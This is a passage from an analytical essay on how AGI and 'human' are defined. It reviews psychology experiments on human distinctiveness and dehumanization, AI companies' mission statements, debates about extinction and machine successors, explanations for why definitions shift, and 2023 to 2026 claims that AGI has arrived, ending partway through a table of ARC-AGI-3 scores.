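The median skilled worker is a harder standard than the well-educated adult because it combines a lawyer, a doctor and someone who tests games for a living, and no one person is all three. The best expert is also a composite. The world's best contract lawyer might do no better than any other educated adult on the other two tests, and would then average 61, well below the machine. So the machine can score below the best expert on every test and still have a higher average than any one of those experts. The percentile thresholds in Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI raise the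 same issue, because the skilled adults used for comparison change from task to task.

"All humans together" is also ambiguous. It can mean the best work people produce when they pool their knowledge and correct each other's mistakes, as in the table, or their total capacity, as in Altman's prediction about data centres.

The usual objection to all five rows is that no standard human exists. *The Relativity of AGI* adds an objection that would apply even if everyone agreed on a representative person. It argues, as do Goldfeder and colleagues, that human ability is adapted to a narrow range of tasks, so matching a human does not amount to general problem-solving ability. On this view, "human-level" is a "sociological comparison" rather than a definition.

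That is right about the theory, but people often want a sociological comparison. An employer deciding whether to use a machine for contracts needs to know how it compares with the lawyers available, not whether either is general in a mathematical sense. A stated sample is enough for that, and anyone who thinks the sample was too weak can test a better one.

A human sample used to define AGI also needs a date. If AI help raised lawyers' median score for drafting contracts from 70 to 90, a machine that matched the old median would fall short of the new one, even though neither the machine nor the definition's wording had changed. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem by comparing AGI with professionals by 2025 standards. Burnell and colleagues instead proposed giving people and machines the same tools. That is a fair test of ability, but it leaves open whether the tools may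 include another AI.

### Which traits people call essential

Philosophers have argued that reason, language, politics and morality, among other things, set humans apart. In the past, the contrast was mostly with animals. The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin wondered what would happen when the contrast was with machines. They had noticed that people discussing the victories of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, often became defensive and turned to what AI still could not do, as Simmons (2023) reports in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?* Social identity theory offers the explanation that people define their own group by contrast with other groups, so a rival that resembles them gives them a reason to look for new differences.

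Santoro and Monin published five studies with 5,111 participants in 2023, under the title *The AI Effect*. (The phrase is also an older name for the tendency to stop calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it.) They began with twenty human attributes, which Simmons lists:

- Shared with AI: computation, logic, language, communication, memory, prediction, following rules, recognising faces, and sensing heat and sound.
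- Distinctive to humans: love, happiness, desires, beliefs, humour, personality, relationships, culture, morality and spirituality.

To check this division, they asked 200 people to rate how capable humans and AI were of each. Humans scored higher on all twenty, but the gap was small for the first ten and large for the rest.

In the main experiment, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable qualities of trees. They then rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctive attributes, such as personality, morality and relationships. Because the articles were assigned at random, the difference must have come from either the article or chance differences between the groups.

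The remaining studies dealt with other explanations. One tested whether the effect came from treating a non-human thing as a person, and another tested whether participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In the last, a statement that AI was advancing produced the effect even without an article.

Santoro and Monin had also predicted that readers of the AI article would rate the shared attributes as less essential to being human, but these readers did not. People who had just read about machines using logic considered logic as essential as readers of the tree article did. Simmons writes that people's sense of human nature "narrowed", but readers of the AI article dropped nothing from the list and only gave more weight to the attributes not shared with AI.

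The division of attributes depends on when participants were asked. Santoro and Monin note in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) that their participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known. Someone who has since spent a year talking to a chatbot may find a sense of humour and a personality less distinctively human. Anyone repeating the study now would have to sort the attributes again first, and the new results would concern a different list. Santoro and Monin leave open whether people will keep finding new distinctions or will get used to AI and stop looking for them.

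### A different result in China

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, found the drop that Santoro and Monin had predicted but not observed. They ran three experiments with 920 Chinese participants, using a common division of the mind into agency (the capacity to think and act) and experience (the capacity to feel). In the first experiment, one group read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency. Another read that robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner were still in their infancy, and a third read nothing. Participants then rated seven abilities, including planning, communication and thought, on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans).

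People who had read about capable robots gave an average of 4.65, compared with 5.20 for those who had read about limited robots and 5.01 for those who had read nothing. The difference between the capable-robot and limited-robot groups has an effect size of d = 0.59. (Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.) The second experiment, with 350 people, produced a similar result for agency, with averages of 4.85 for the capable-robot group and 5.27 for the limited-robot group. Participants also answered questions about experience, including desires, emotions and personality, but those averages, 6.12 and 6.19, did not differ significantly.

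The two teams' findings seem opposite. Santoro and Monin's participants raised their ratings of the traits that machines lack and left the shared traits unchanged, while Xu's lowered their ratings of the shared traits and left the rest unchanged. Xu and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the shared traits in earlier studies included computation and detecting sounds, which people have long associated with machines and may never have considered very important to being human. Second, earlier studies compared people who had read about AI with people who had not, whereas both of Xu's main groups read about robots, so both may already have been thinking of feelings as the main difference between humans and machines. The ratings of experience also had little room to rise, since they averaged above 6 out of 7.

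A third explanation is the form of the question. Santoro and Monin asked how essential a trait was to being human. On Xu's scale, people had to choose between humans and robots, so a lower score could mean that planning now seemed more essential to robots rather than less essential to humans. Someone who considered planning vital to both would have to pick the middle of the scale. The average stayed above the midpoint of 4 in every group, so participants on the whole still assigned agency to humans.

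Xu and colleagues think the cause is "distinctiveness threat", the feeling that the boundary between humans and machines is blurring. Participants who read about capable robots reported more of this feeling (5.10 against 4.09 on a seven-point scale), but in the statistical model it accounted for only about a fifth of the total effect (0.08 of 0.42 points). In the third experiment, the researchers tried to change the threat directly by having people read either that robots' behaviour was enough to establish humanlike agency or that it was not. The ratings changed by 0.21 points. But the texts also changed what readers believed about robots' abilities, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate the effect of the threat from that of the belief.

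The traits people call essential to humans may also differ from the traits they show in themselves. In the main study of *AI assessment changes human behavior*, 2,370 participants ranked their own attributes for an assessment. Those who expected an AI to assess them presented themselves as slightly more analytical than those who expected a person. A third group first wrote down a reason why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition, and then presented themselves as less analytical than either of the other groups. The effects were very small, but they go against the idea that people always respond to AI by stressing their feelings. Job applicants seem to stress whatever the assessor is likely to reward.

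### When machines seem to have feelings

While Santoro and Monin measured what people think a human is, Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, measured the degree to which people see others as human. They hypothesized that a machine with social and emotional skills seems to have something like a human mind, so observers see machines and people as more alike. Because the machine still seems to have less of a mind than a person, they expected the rating of the machine to rise and the rating of people to fall. Psychologists call this assimilation. In an earlier experiment of the same kind, people who had been thinking about a politician involved in a scandal trusted politicians in general less.

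Kim and McGill preregistered five main studies, recording their plans before collecting data. In the first, 195 people watched a video of the humanoid robot Atlas either dancing or running an obstacle course. All read the same description of it as a search-and-rescue machine. Those who saw it dance attributed more of a mind to it and were more willing to support three measures that would make workers' lives worse: replacing meals with shakes, housing workers in tiny capsule rooms, and tracking their every movement with a wristband. Average support was 3.04 out of 7 after the dance and 2.64 after the obstacle course (d = 0.38). Watching the dance did not increase people's desire for power or make them like humans less, which counts against the idea that they were reacting to a threat.

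The third study separated emotional from intellectual ability. Its 651 participants read about one of three imaginary AI services: a therapy program that responds to subtle emotions, a program that makes complex medical diagnoses, or a simple program that summarises questionnaires. They then rated people in general on a scale of dehumanization, with items such as whether a person would be "mechanical and cold, like a robot". The average was 3.12 after the therapy program, 2.92 after the diagnosis program and 2.86 after the questionnaire program. The last two did not differ significantly, so high intellectual ability without apparent feelings had no detectable effect on how participants rated people.

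The last two studies involved small amounts of real money. In one, 280 people read either that AI could understand emotions astonishingly well or that it could not really do so, then rated both AI and a random stranger on a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a fully mature human). They then read about harsh working conditions at Amazon and chose which gift card they would receive if they won a draw. In the other, 331 people read about a customer-service assistant, rated it and a human operator on the same scale, and could donate a 25-cent bonus to a fund for the mental health of customer-service staff.

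| | Emotionally skilled AI | Emotionally limited AI |
|---|---|---|
| Humanness of AI (first study) | 41 | 27 |
| Humanness of a stranger (first study) | 78 | 83 |
| Chose the Amazon gift card | 65% | 52% |
| Humanness of the virtual assistant (second study) | 39 | 28 |
| Humanness of a human operator (second study) | 84 | 88 |
| Donated the bonus | 37% | 50% |

In both studies, the gap between the AI and the stranger narrowed mostly because participants rated the AI higher. The gap shrank by 20 points, about 14 from higher ratings of the AI and 6 from lower ratings of the stranger. "Dehumanization" is therefore a strong word for the result, since participants still rated a stranger almost twice as high as the AI.

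The gift-card study also had no neutral group, and its article about limited AI praised "intrinsic human empathy and intuition". That article may have raised readers' opinion of people, so the other article may not have lowered it. The study of three AI services is better evidence on this point, because the questionnaire program served as a neutral comparison and the therapy program still produced more dehumanization.

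The other problem is that the studies are small. According to the *Methodological Details Appendix*, a comparison of two groups with 200 people in total has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.40. By the same arithmetic, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.25 requires about 500 people. The two money studies had 280 and 331 participants, and the ratings of people differed by d = 0.27 and 0.23. Small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it. The effect probably exists, since it went in the predicted direction in every main study, but the published figures are likely to be too high.

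### Why both results can be true

Kim and McGill reversed the effect in their second study. The 451 participants watched the same two videos, but half also read that the robot could see infrared, ultraviolet, X-rays and heat. The dancing robot led to more dehumanization than the running one among participants who didn't read this (3.32 against 2.99), but to less among those who did (2.83 against 3.16).

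Kim and McGill explain this with a general theory of judgement. People judge a category to be more like an example that seems typical of it, and less like an extreme example, which they treat as a standard for comparison. For instance, people rate themselves as more athletic when they compare themselves with a moderately athletic figure, but less athletic when they compare themselves with the basketball player Michael Jordan. A robot with X-ray vision is too unlike a person to count as one, so people seem more human next to it. The reversal also weakens the rival explanation that impressive machines make people look incompetent, because in that case the robot with the extra powers should have produced the most dehumanization.

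The same theory can accommodate Santoro and Monin's findings. Their participants thought about AI as something different from people and gave more weight to the differences. Kim and McGill's participants thought about machines that seemed to share the capacity for feeling, the most important of those differences, and they saw less contrast between the two categories. Kim and McGill cite Santoro and Monin's work to support their argument that emotion is central to how people distinguish humans from AI.

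The two teams also asked different questions, one about the standard for being human and the other about how far actual people meet it. Someone can come to see love and humour as more essential to being human and, after talking to a charming chatbot, also find the average stranger a little shallow. The two reactions might even reinforce each other, because a higher standard of warmth is harder for a stranger to meet. *Artefacts of Change* anticipates both reactions to humanoid robots: a continual search for new traits that set people apart, and a more mechanical view of human nature.

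This explanation is pieced together from separate experiments. A direct test would ask the same participants both sets of questions after they had read about a clever machine, an emotionally skilled one or neither. If the explanation is right, reading about the clever machine should make participants rate feelings as more important without changing their opinions of other people, and reading about the emotionally skilled one should lower those opinions. The emotionally skilled machine's effect on the list of essential traits is harder to predict, because such a machine would remove the distinction people had been relying on.

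Unlike the surveys of AGI and sentience, experiments can establish causes, but these measured answers within minutes of a single article or video. Kim and McGill describe the exposure as brief and the change as possibly temporary. Someone who uses a chatbot every day for a year might grow used to it, or the small effects might add up. The Oxford Internet Institute's *The Social Effects of AI Interaction* describes a project on this question that runs from January to December 2026. Its randomised trial follows people over several months to see whether using language models changes how they see, help and harm others, and whether a chatbot's apparent gender affects their beliefs about men and women.

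It is also unclear whether culture affects the results. Xu's experiments went beyond the United States and Britain, where much of this research was done, but they also used a different scale and different texts. Their results could therefore differ from Santoro and Monin's because of the country, the method or the progress of AI between the two sets of experiments. Running both questionnaires in both countries at the same time would separate these explanations.

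### Humanity as the beneficiary of AI

The third use of "human" appears in the mission statements of AI companies. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Anthropic describes its purpose as developing advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity, and Google DeepMind wants to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Few people would object to these statements, partly because they do not specify who has to benefit or by how much.

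"Benefits all of humanity" could mean that every person is better off, or that people are better off in total. Suppose AI made seven billion people $1,000 a year richer and one billion people $3,000 a year poorer. The net gain would be $4 trillion, so humanity would have benefited in the second sense but not in the first. The word "all" suggests the first, though hardly any large economic change has ever met that standard. In its charter, OpenAI promises broadly shared benefits and says it will avoid uses of AGI that unduly concentrate power, but it sets no threshold for either.

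Including future people makes this harder. If waiting ten years made AI safer, later generations would gain, but some patients alive today would die of diseases that AI might have helped to cure. "Long-term benefit" suggests favouring later generations, while "all of humanity" is ambiguous. The statements also leave out animals and any machines that can suffer. A company could in principle fulfil its mission using billions of miserable digital workers, unless it counted them as part of humanity.

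### Humanity as the survivor

Whether digital minds could count as part of humanity matters most in arguments about extinction. Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), defined an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" or the lasting destruction of its potential. Because this definition does not mention humans, it would not automatically count as an existential catastrophe if our species died out and intelligent machines we had built flourished. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), kept the word "humanity" but broadened it to include any new kinds of moral agents we might create.

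In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec regarded intelligent robots as humanity's descendants, who would inherit our culture instead of our genes and eventually take our place. Parents do not usually consider it a disaster that their children will outlive them, and on this view there is no deep reason why those children must be biological.

The philosopher Bernard Williams defended the opposite attitude in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He saw no need to prove that humans are the most valuable beings in the universe before taking their side. If wise and well-meaning aliens concluded that the world would be better without us, he thought, anyone who agreed would have forgotten which side they were on. The same could be said about wise and well-meaning machines. Nicholas Agar, in *Humanity's End* (2010), objected even to people radically altering themselves, because some experiences valuable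 to humans may have no value for the beings who replace them. He also considered it irrational to copy one's mind into a computer and discard the body if the copy might not be conscious.

Part of this dispute is about a factual question, whether the successors would have experiences. Bostrom has also imagined a future full of technological marvels in which nobody is conscious, and compared it to a Disneyland without children. He and Agar would both regard that as a terrible outcome. But answering the factual question would not end the argument, because Williams's loyalty is to human beings, and proof that the machines were happy would give him no reason to transfer it.

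How the replacement happens also matters. The phrase "our successors are machines" could describe a future in which machines kill everyone or one in which people gradually and willingly become digital over several centuries. Most people would find the first appalling whatever the machines were like afterwards. An argument that the second is acceptable does not justify the first, even if both end with the same population.

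The ambiguity can also affect forecasts. Imagine a forecaster who is certain that by 2100 everyone will have chosen to live on as a digital copy. The forecaster should put the probability of human extinction by that year at 0% if the copies count as human and 100% if they do not. Few people expect anything so extreme, but a survey could easily remove the ambiguity by adding a sentence on whether digital descendants count as survivors.

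## Why the definitions keep changing: four explanations

People give four explanations for why the standard for machine intelligence keeps moving. The first is that people habitually dismiss whatever machines have just learned to do. The second is that a rough idea needs more detail as the thing it describes gets closer to being built. The third is that people will always disagree about words like "intelligence", and the fourth is that some people benefit from keeping the definitions vague. More than one of these can be true, but they predict different things about which way thresholds will move and whether the dispute will end.

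### Discounting

One explanation is that people stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI quoted in Wikipedia's *AI effect*, wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to play good checkers or solve simple problems, "there was a chorus of critics to say, 'that's not thinking'". The MIT researcher Rodney Brooks suggested a reason in Prospect's *There's more to AI than meets the eye* (2002): "every time we figure out a piece of it, it stops being magical". If this is right, the threshold for intelligence should rise after each success and never fall.

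Chess is the usual example. People had treated skill at chess as a sign of thinking, but it counted for much less after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. The same article says that GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025 and that the result got little news coverage.

There are at least three accounts of why people discount machine intelligence. Brooks argues that a process looks less intelligent once people understand it. Turing had made a similar point, and *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) infers that he expected experts in particular to explain away a machine's intelligence. Douglas Hofstadter, as Scientific American describes his view, thinks people downgrade a task to keep humanity special. Even the makers of large language models only partly understand them,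 so Brooks's account implies that people would discount these models less than a chess program, whereas Hofstadter's does not. Santoro and Monin's experiments only partly support Hofstadter's account, because participants did not downgrade the traits that humans share with machines.

The third explanation is that people value a skill less once machines can do it. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) argues that calculators made perfect arithmetic less valued in people too, and less common in intelligence tests, and that search engines may be doing the same to encyclopedic knowledge. If so, people can discount a machine's abilities without being prejudiced against machines.

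Changing a definition may also be a reasonable correction. Chollet cites the observation that AI researchers have been very successful at building systems that perform supposedly intelligent tasks "without featuring intelligence". Anyone who thought excellent chess required broad intelligence learned from Deep Blue that it didn't. *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2017) calls moving the goalposts a "positive development", because researchers discovered that machines could imitate some speech and vision tasks before anyone had worked out how people do them.

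Historical evidence also counts against discounting. In 1950 Turing expected usage to loosen, predicting that by the end of the century people would "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted" (quoted in The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test*). AI researchers were themselves partly responsible for the credit the field lost. Prospect reports that after years of broken promises they had been dropping the name "AI" since the late 1980s in favour of narrower ones such as "neural networks", so the public had less reason to connect a handwriting reader with AI.

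### The blue-dot experiments

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies of how categories expand. In the first, 21 students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. After 200 dots, blue ones became rarer for some students, who began to call dots blue that they had earlier said were not. Neither warning people in advance nor paying them to be consistent prevented this. People also expanded their categories of threatening faces and unethical research proposals when these became rarer.

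This result runs in the opposite direction from discounting. The category widened as its members became rare, whereas discounting means that "intelligent" narrows as capable machines become common. The fifth study matches discounting better, because people grew less likely to call a given dot blue as blue dots became more common. The main result fits a different category, "things only humans can do", which people may stretch to include doubtful examples as clear ones run out.

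Even the fifth study only resembles discounting. The shift mostly concerned dots near the border between blue and purple, while chess had been a central example of intelligence. The students also learned nothing new about how dots work and had no pride at stake, so the study can't test Brooks's account or Hofstadter's. It does make a simpler mechanism plausible, that people judge each machine against others they have recently seen. A direct test would show people a series of machine performances, increase the share of impressive ones, and measure whether people became less willing to call a middling one intelligent.

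In a later experiment, *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) had people judge whether dots were blue, 600 times without feedback and 600 times being told after each answer whether it was right. When the share of blue dots fell from a half to a tenth, people counted more shades as blue without feedback and fewer with it. Nobody can tell you whether you were right to call a machine intelligent, so the condition without feedback is closer to how people judge machines. An agreed test of AGI would provide some feedback, but it might not keep the standard fixed, because feedback in the experiment reversed the shift instead of removing it.

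### Proximity

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares AGI to the destination of a drive to the Bay Area. A driver leaving New York can head for "the Bay Area" for days without choosing between San Francisco, Oakland and San Jose, because the road is the same for all three. As the driver gets close, they need a more specific destination.

On this view, the concept of AGI could have been meaningful all along, and disputes have grown because machines have come closer to it. In 1997 no machine came close to meeting any serious definition of AGI, so it made no practical difference which one people used. By 2025, Aguilera Briones found, the same systems met some definitions but not others. Krakauer's figures, though based on few models, also fit this explanation, since scores on different tests rose together until 2024 and then began to diverge. If the explanation is right, arguments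 will become more frequent and more detailed as machines approach the goal, and will fade once machines have passed every threshold that people might have meant by AGI.

One objection is that people disagreed about definitions long before machines were close to meeting them. Aguilera Briones mentions a survey from about two decades ago that collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. Irving's comparison is compatible with this, since people can hold different definitions for years without having to argue over them. Searle's argument is harder to reconcile with the comparison, because in 1980 he was already disputing whether any performance could establish that a machine has a mind.

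Irving's comparison also assumes that the possible destinations are near each other. "Portland" is a poor instruction for a driver in Chicago, because one Portland is in Oregon and the other is in Maine. Building a machine that learns new games from a few examples may take similar research to building one that replaces most office workers, or it may take different research from the start. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* takes the second view. It describes a "generality debt", in which researchers rely on a vague idea of generality to postpone decisions about what they are building, and then have more work to do later. The comparison is strongest for definitions based on performance at mental tasks, which are close together, and weakest for those that require a mind or a change in the economy.

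### Essential contestation

The philosopher Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that some disputes about words are endless without being confused. He imagined a sport in which teams bowl at skittles and the champions are whoever plays best, with no points and no judges. One team relies on speed, another on direction, another on spin. Each team's supporters call it the champion, and each can give good reasons, because all these qualities matter and no rule says how much. Gallie thought that art, democracy and social justice work in the same way. He set seven conditions, which AGI meets to different degrees:

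| Gallie's condition | Does AGI meet it? |
|---|---|
| 1. The word credits something with a valued achievement | Mostly. Even people who fear AGI use the word to credit a machine with ability |
| 2. The achievement has several parts | Yes. Reasoning, memory and learning are examples |
| 3. People can rank the parts differently | Yes. Chollet puts learning first, and OpenAI's charter puts paid work first |
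| 4. The achievement can change with circumstances in ways nobody can predict | Yes. Few people in 1997 expected tests of AI agents using software |
| 5. Each side knows that others contest its use and has some grasp of their criteria | Yes among researchers, often not among the public |
| 6. All sides accept the authority of an original example | Doubtful. No AGI existed for people to imitate |
| 7. Competition between the uses plausibly helps to develop the achievement | Unclear |

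The human mind is the obvious candidate for AGI's original example, although Legg and Hutter set no human standard, and Goldfeder and colleagues deny that human intelligence is general. Gallie applied the requirement for an original example fairly loosely. He accepted a long, vague tradition of revolts and reforms as the example for democracy, so the tradition of research since Turing might serve as one for AGI. Aguilera Briones leaves the question open and claims only a partial fit.

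Gallie added the sixth and seventh conditions to separate essentially contested concepts from muddled ones, in which a single word covers two or more ideas that nobody needed to fight about. If AGI fails them, it could be a muddled concept even though it meets the first five. In that case, giving each idea its own name should end the argument. If AGI is essentially contested, people will go on fighting for the name after everyone has stated their definition, because the name carries approval. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues support the second reading when they trace the lack of an agreed definition of intelligence to conflicting values.

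One argument is that more evidence will not settle the matter, because a verdict depends partly on how much each ability counts, and tests measure only how well a machine does on each one. Aguilera Briones gives the example of a 2023 claim that an early version of GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI. Critics largely agreed about what the model did but disputed whether it counted.

This is convincing for machines with uneven abilities, but less so for machines that are good at everything. Suppose one judge gives learning 70% of the weight and paid work 30%, and another does the reverse. A machine that scores 40 for learning and 90 for work gets 55 from the first judge and 75 from the second, so if the pass mark is 70, only the second judge passes it. A machine that scores 95 for both gets 95 whatever the weights. Evidence can therefore end the dispute in practice, unless somebody adds a new ability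 to the list, which Gallie's fourth condition implies will happen.

### Interest

Gallie noted that people usually attribute endless practical disputes to conflicting interests and dismiss each side's arguments as excuses, which he thought was sometimes a mistake. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender think this explanation is largely right for AGI. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), they call AGI a "vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance, and say its definitions mainly serve the financial interests of the organisations trying to build it or the beliefs of fringe ideologies. In their account, the promise of AGI attracts investment and public money, helps to justify limits on regulation, and lets companies avoid accountability. The vagueness helps because nobody can show that such a promise has been broken.

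*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes a funding round of up to $40 billion in April 2025 that valued OpenAI at $300 billion and was explicitly meant to pay for AGI research. Researchers may have chosen terms to attract funding since the field began. According to Bender (2026), "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from its first use, in a proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth in 1956. The proposers needed a label that would cover their varied problems, appeal to funders and set their work apart from the rival field of cybernetics.

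This evidence shows that companies raised money while the term was vague, but not that they raised it because the term was vague, or that anyone kept it vague for that purpose. Investors might have invested as much in a precise promise to automate half of office work. The vagueness also predates the money, since researchers disagreed about AGI when it had almost no commercial value. In the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, where deciding whether AGI had been achieved had direct financial consequences, financial interest seems to have led to a more precise definition. Hanna and Bender themselves describe the reported $100 billion profit test as much better defined than the alternatives. That example fits their claim that definitions follow financial arrangements, but not the claim that vagueness serves those arrangements.

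Defenders of the companies can reply that sceptics have interests too. A critic who has built a career on saying that AI is overhyped loses standing if the threshold is low enough for machines to meet. Hanna and Bender's article ends with a reading list that includes their own book, *The AI Con*. The reply is partly fair, although book royalties are tiny compared with a $40 billion investment. Interests can therefore push thresholds in either direction.

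A definition can be good even if the people proposing it stand to gain from it. Aguilera Briones says that a criterion from someone who profits from the verdict is "not thereby false", but compares it to a safety standard written by the company it regulates. Levels of AGI came from Google DeepMind, which had products to sell, yet its framework is clearer than most academic alternatives and gave the chatbots of 2023 only its lowest AGI rating. The sensible precaution is to let an interested party propose a definition and have someone else test against it.

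### Where the predictions differ

| Explanation | Direction of thresholds | What should set off a change | After machines pass every current test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting | Up | A machine succeeds at a task | People add new requirements |
| Proximity | Up or down, as people fill in details | Definitions start to give different verdicts | Dispute fades |
| Essential contestation | Up or down | New circumstances make another ability seem important | Dispute continues |
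| Interest | Whichever way helps the speaker | The speaker's stake changes | Dispute lasts as long as the verdict is worth something |

Published definitions do not show the steady rise in requirements that discounting predicts. For example, the 2023 definition of "Competent AGI" leaves out the physical work that Nilsson's employment test included in 2005. But these definitions come from different authors, and discounting is a claim about people changing their minds. Testing it requires statements by the same people before and after a machine succeeds at a task, including why they thought the task needed intelligence.

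The interest explanation is easiest to test when a speaker's stake changes while AI technology stays the same. If interest is the main cause, a researcher who leaves a university for an AI company, or a company whose contract stops mentioning AGI, should adopt a more convenient definition soon afterwards. If the definition changes only when a new model appears, one of the other explanations is more likely.

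Chess offers a small test of whether disputes fade. Nobody now argues about whether computers play better than people, because machines so far surpassed the best players that it stopped mattering which people they were compared with, as proximity predicts. McCorduck wrote on the website Edge that the separate argument over whether machines can think was heated throughout the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s "until the answer was, Of course". In McCorduck's view, the definition of thinking was a social question, and the generation of intellectuals who had staked their identity on it grew too old to ask it with conviction. If that is right, a dispute about a word of praise can end without anyone winning it, which Gallie's account does not predict. The arguments over LaMDA and Claude suggest that such a dispute can also restart over another word.

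## Announcements that AGI has arrived, 2023 to 2026

Comparing an announcement that AGI has arrived with the objections to it can show which part of the definition was in dispute. A few cases can't show how common such disputes are, because the press reports the boldest claims by the best-known people, and engineers who privately decide that a model does or doesn't qualify leave no record.

### Claims from 2023 to early 2026

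In March 2023, researchers at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, about an early version of GPT-4. *Sparks* stopped short of claiming that AGI had arrived, and the dispute that followed was about the threshold for AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 on an AGI scale that Hendrycks and colleagues published two years later.

In an essay the same year, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University made the claim without qualification. They based it on language models' ability to do things outside their direct training. A language model is trained on one narrow task, predicting the next word, but Agüera y Arcas argues, as Musser reports, that doing this well takes grammar and considerable knowledge of the world. He calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it gains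 a much broader capacity. People who lose language through brain damage may still play chess or do mathematics, but Agüera y Arcas says language models have no such clean division between language and reasoning.

His definition measures breadth, sets a very low threshold and doesn't compare the model with humans. Its weakness is that attempting any question is much easier than answering it well, so a model that tried everything and failed at most of it would still seem to qualify.

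In January 2025 Altman claimed only that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. Brockman still placed it in the future in April 2026, when he said that text models were "going to go to AGI", according to Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was ahead of both. His statements over two and a half years used several standards:

- In 2024 he said that if AGI meant passing almost any test designed for people, it might arrive within five years, as the Chinese technology writer 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, recalls.
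- In March 2026 he said "We've achieved AGI", which Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, reported along with the lack of agreement on what it meant. Huang pointed to the success of OpenClaw, software for running AI agents, and said that an AI could run a $1 billion company, though not Nvidia.
- On an earnings call for the quarter ending in August 2026, he called the milestone senseless and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks.
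- On 6 September 2026 he wrote "AGI has arrived", this time about GPT-6 Astra.

The March and August statements come from TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. "AGI for certain tasks" drops generality, the one feature nearly every definition shares. The March and September statements also conflict, because if AGI existed in March, it can't have arrived with Astra.

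### Brockman and Huang on GPT-6 Astra

At the launch briefing on 3 September, Brockman said, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*). He was vaguer in an interview recorded before the launch, saying that most people's threshold for AGI would fall among the previous model, Astra and the next one (Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*). He added that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise, but "it hasn't played out like that at all".

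Sources disagree about whether Brockman had a definition of AGI in mind. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) finds that neither he nor Huang specified one. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) says that Brockman used "generally smarter than humans" and attributes the phrase to OpenAI's charter, but the charter refers to economically valuable work. The outlet's launch-day report, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), gives the phrase as OpenAI's definition and then quotes Brockman as leaving it "up to the reader to decide". He may never have used the phrase himself. Without a definition from him in April or September, it is impossible to tell whether he had changed his standard or had just seen a better model.

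吴 distinguishes between saying that Astra is AGI and saying that we have entered the AGI era. The first is a technical claim, so the speaker should explain the definition, conditions and tests behind it. The second is a judgement about a period of history and is far more open to interpretation. Brockman made both statements on the same day, but presented the claim that Astra is AGI as a personal opinion.

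Altman was less enthusiastic on a podcast before the launch, where he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and said it was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", according to Information Age. Asked how significant a declaration of AGI would be, he said it would have no significance.

Huang neither hedged his claim nor defined AGI. He was replying to Chase Lochmiller, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Lochmiller's company, Crusoe, built the data centre there in which OpenAI trained Astra. Huang added that OpenAI had used more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were coming. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. The Next Web points out that this helps to explain why the firmest claim came from a supplier, though it doesn't make the claim false. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling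 for extreme caution and predicting voluntary slowdowns. The post doesn't seem to have excited investors. According to the headline of *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026), the market didn't care.

### Why one model had two scores

The strongest evidence behind the Astra claims was ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar puzzle games on which the model scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that uses OpenAI's own memory features. ARC Prize published both scores at every level of reasoning effort:

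| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | With OpenAI's adapter | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
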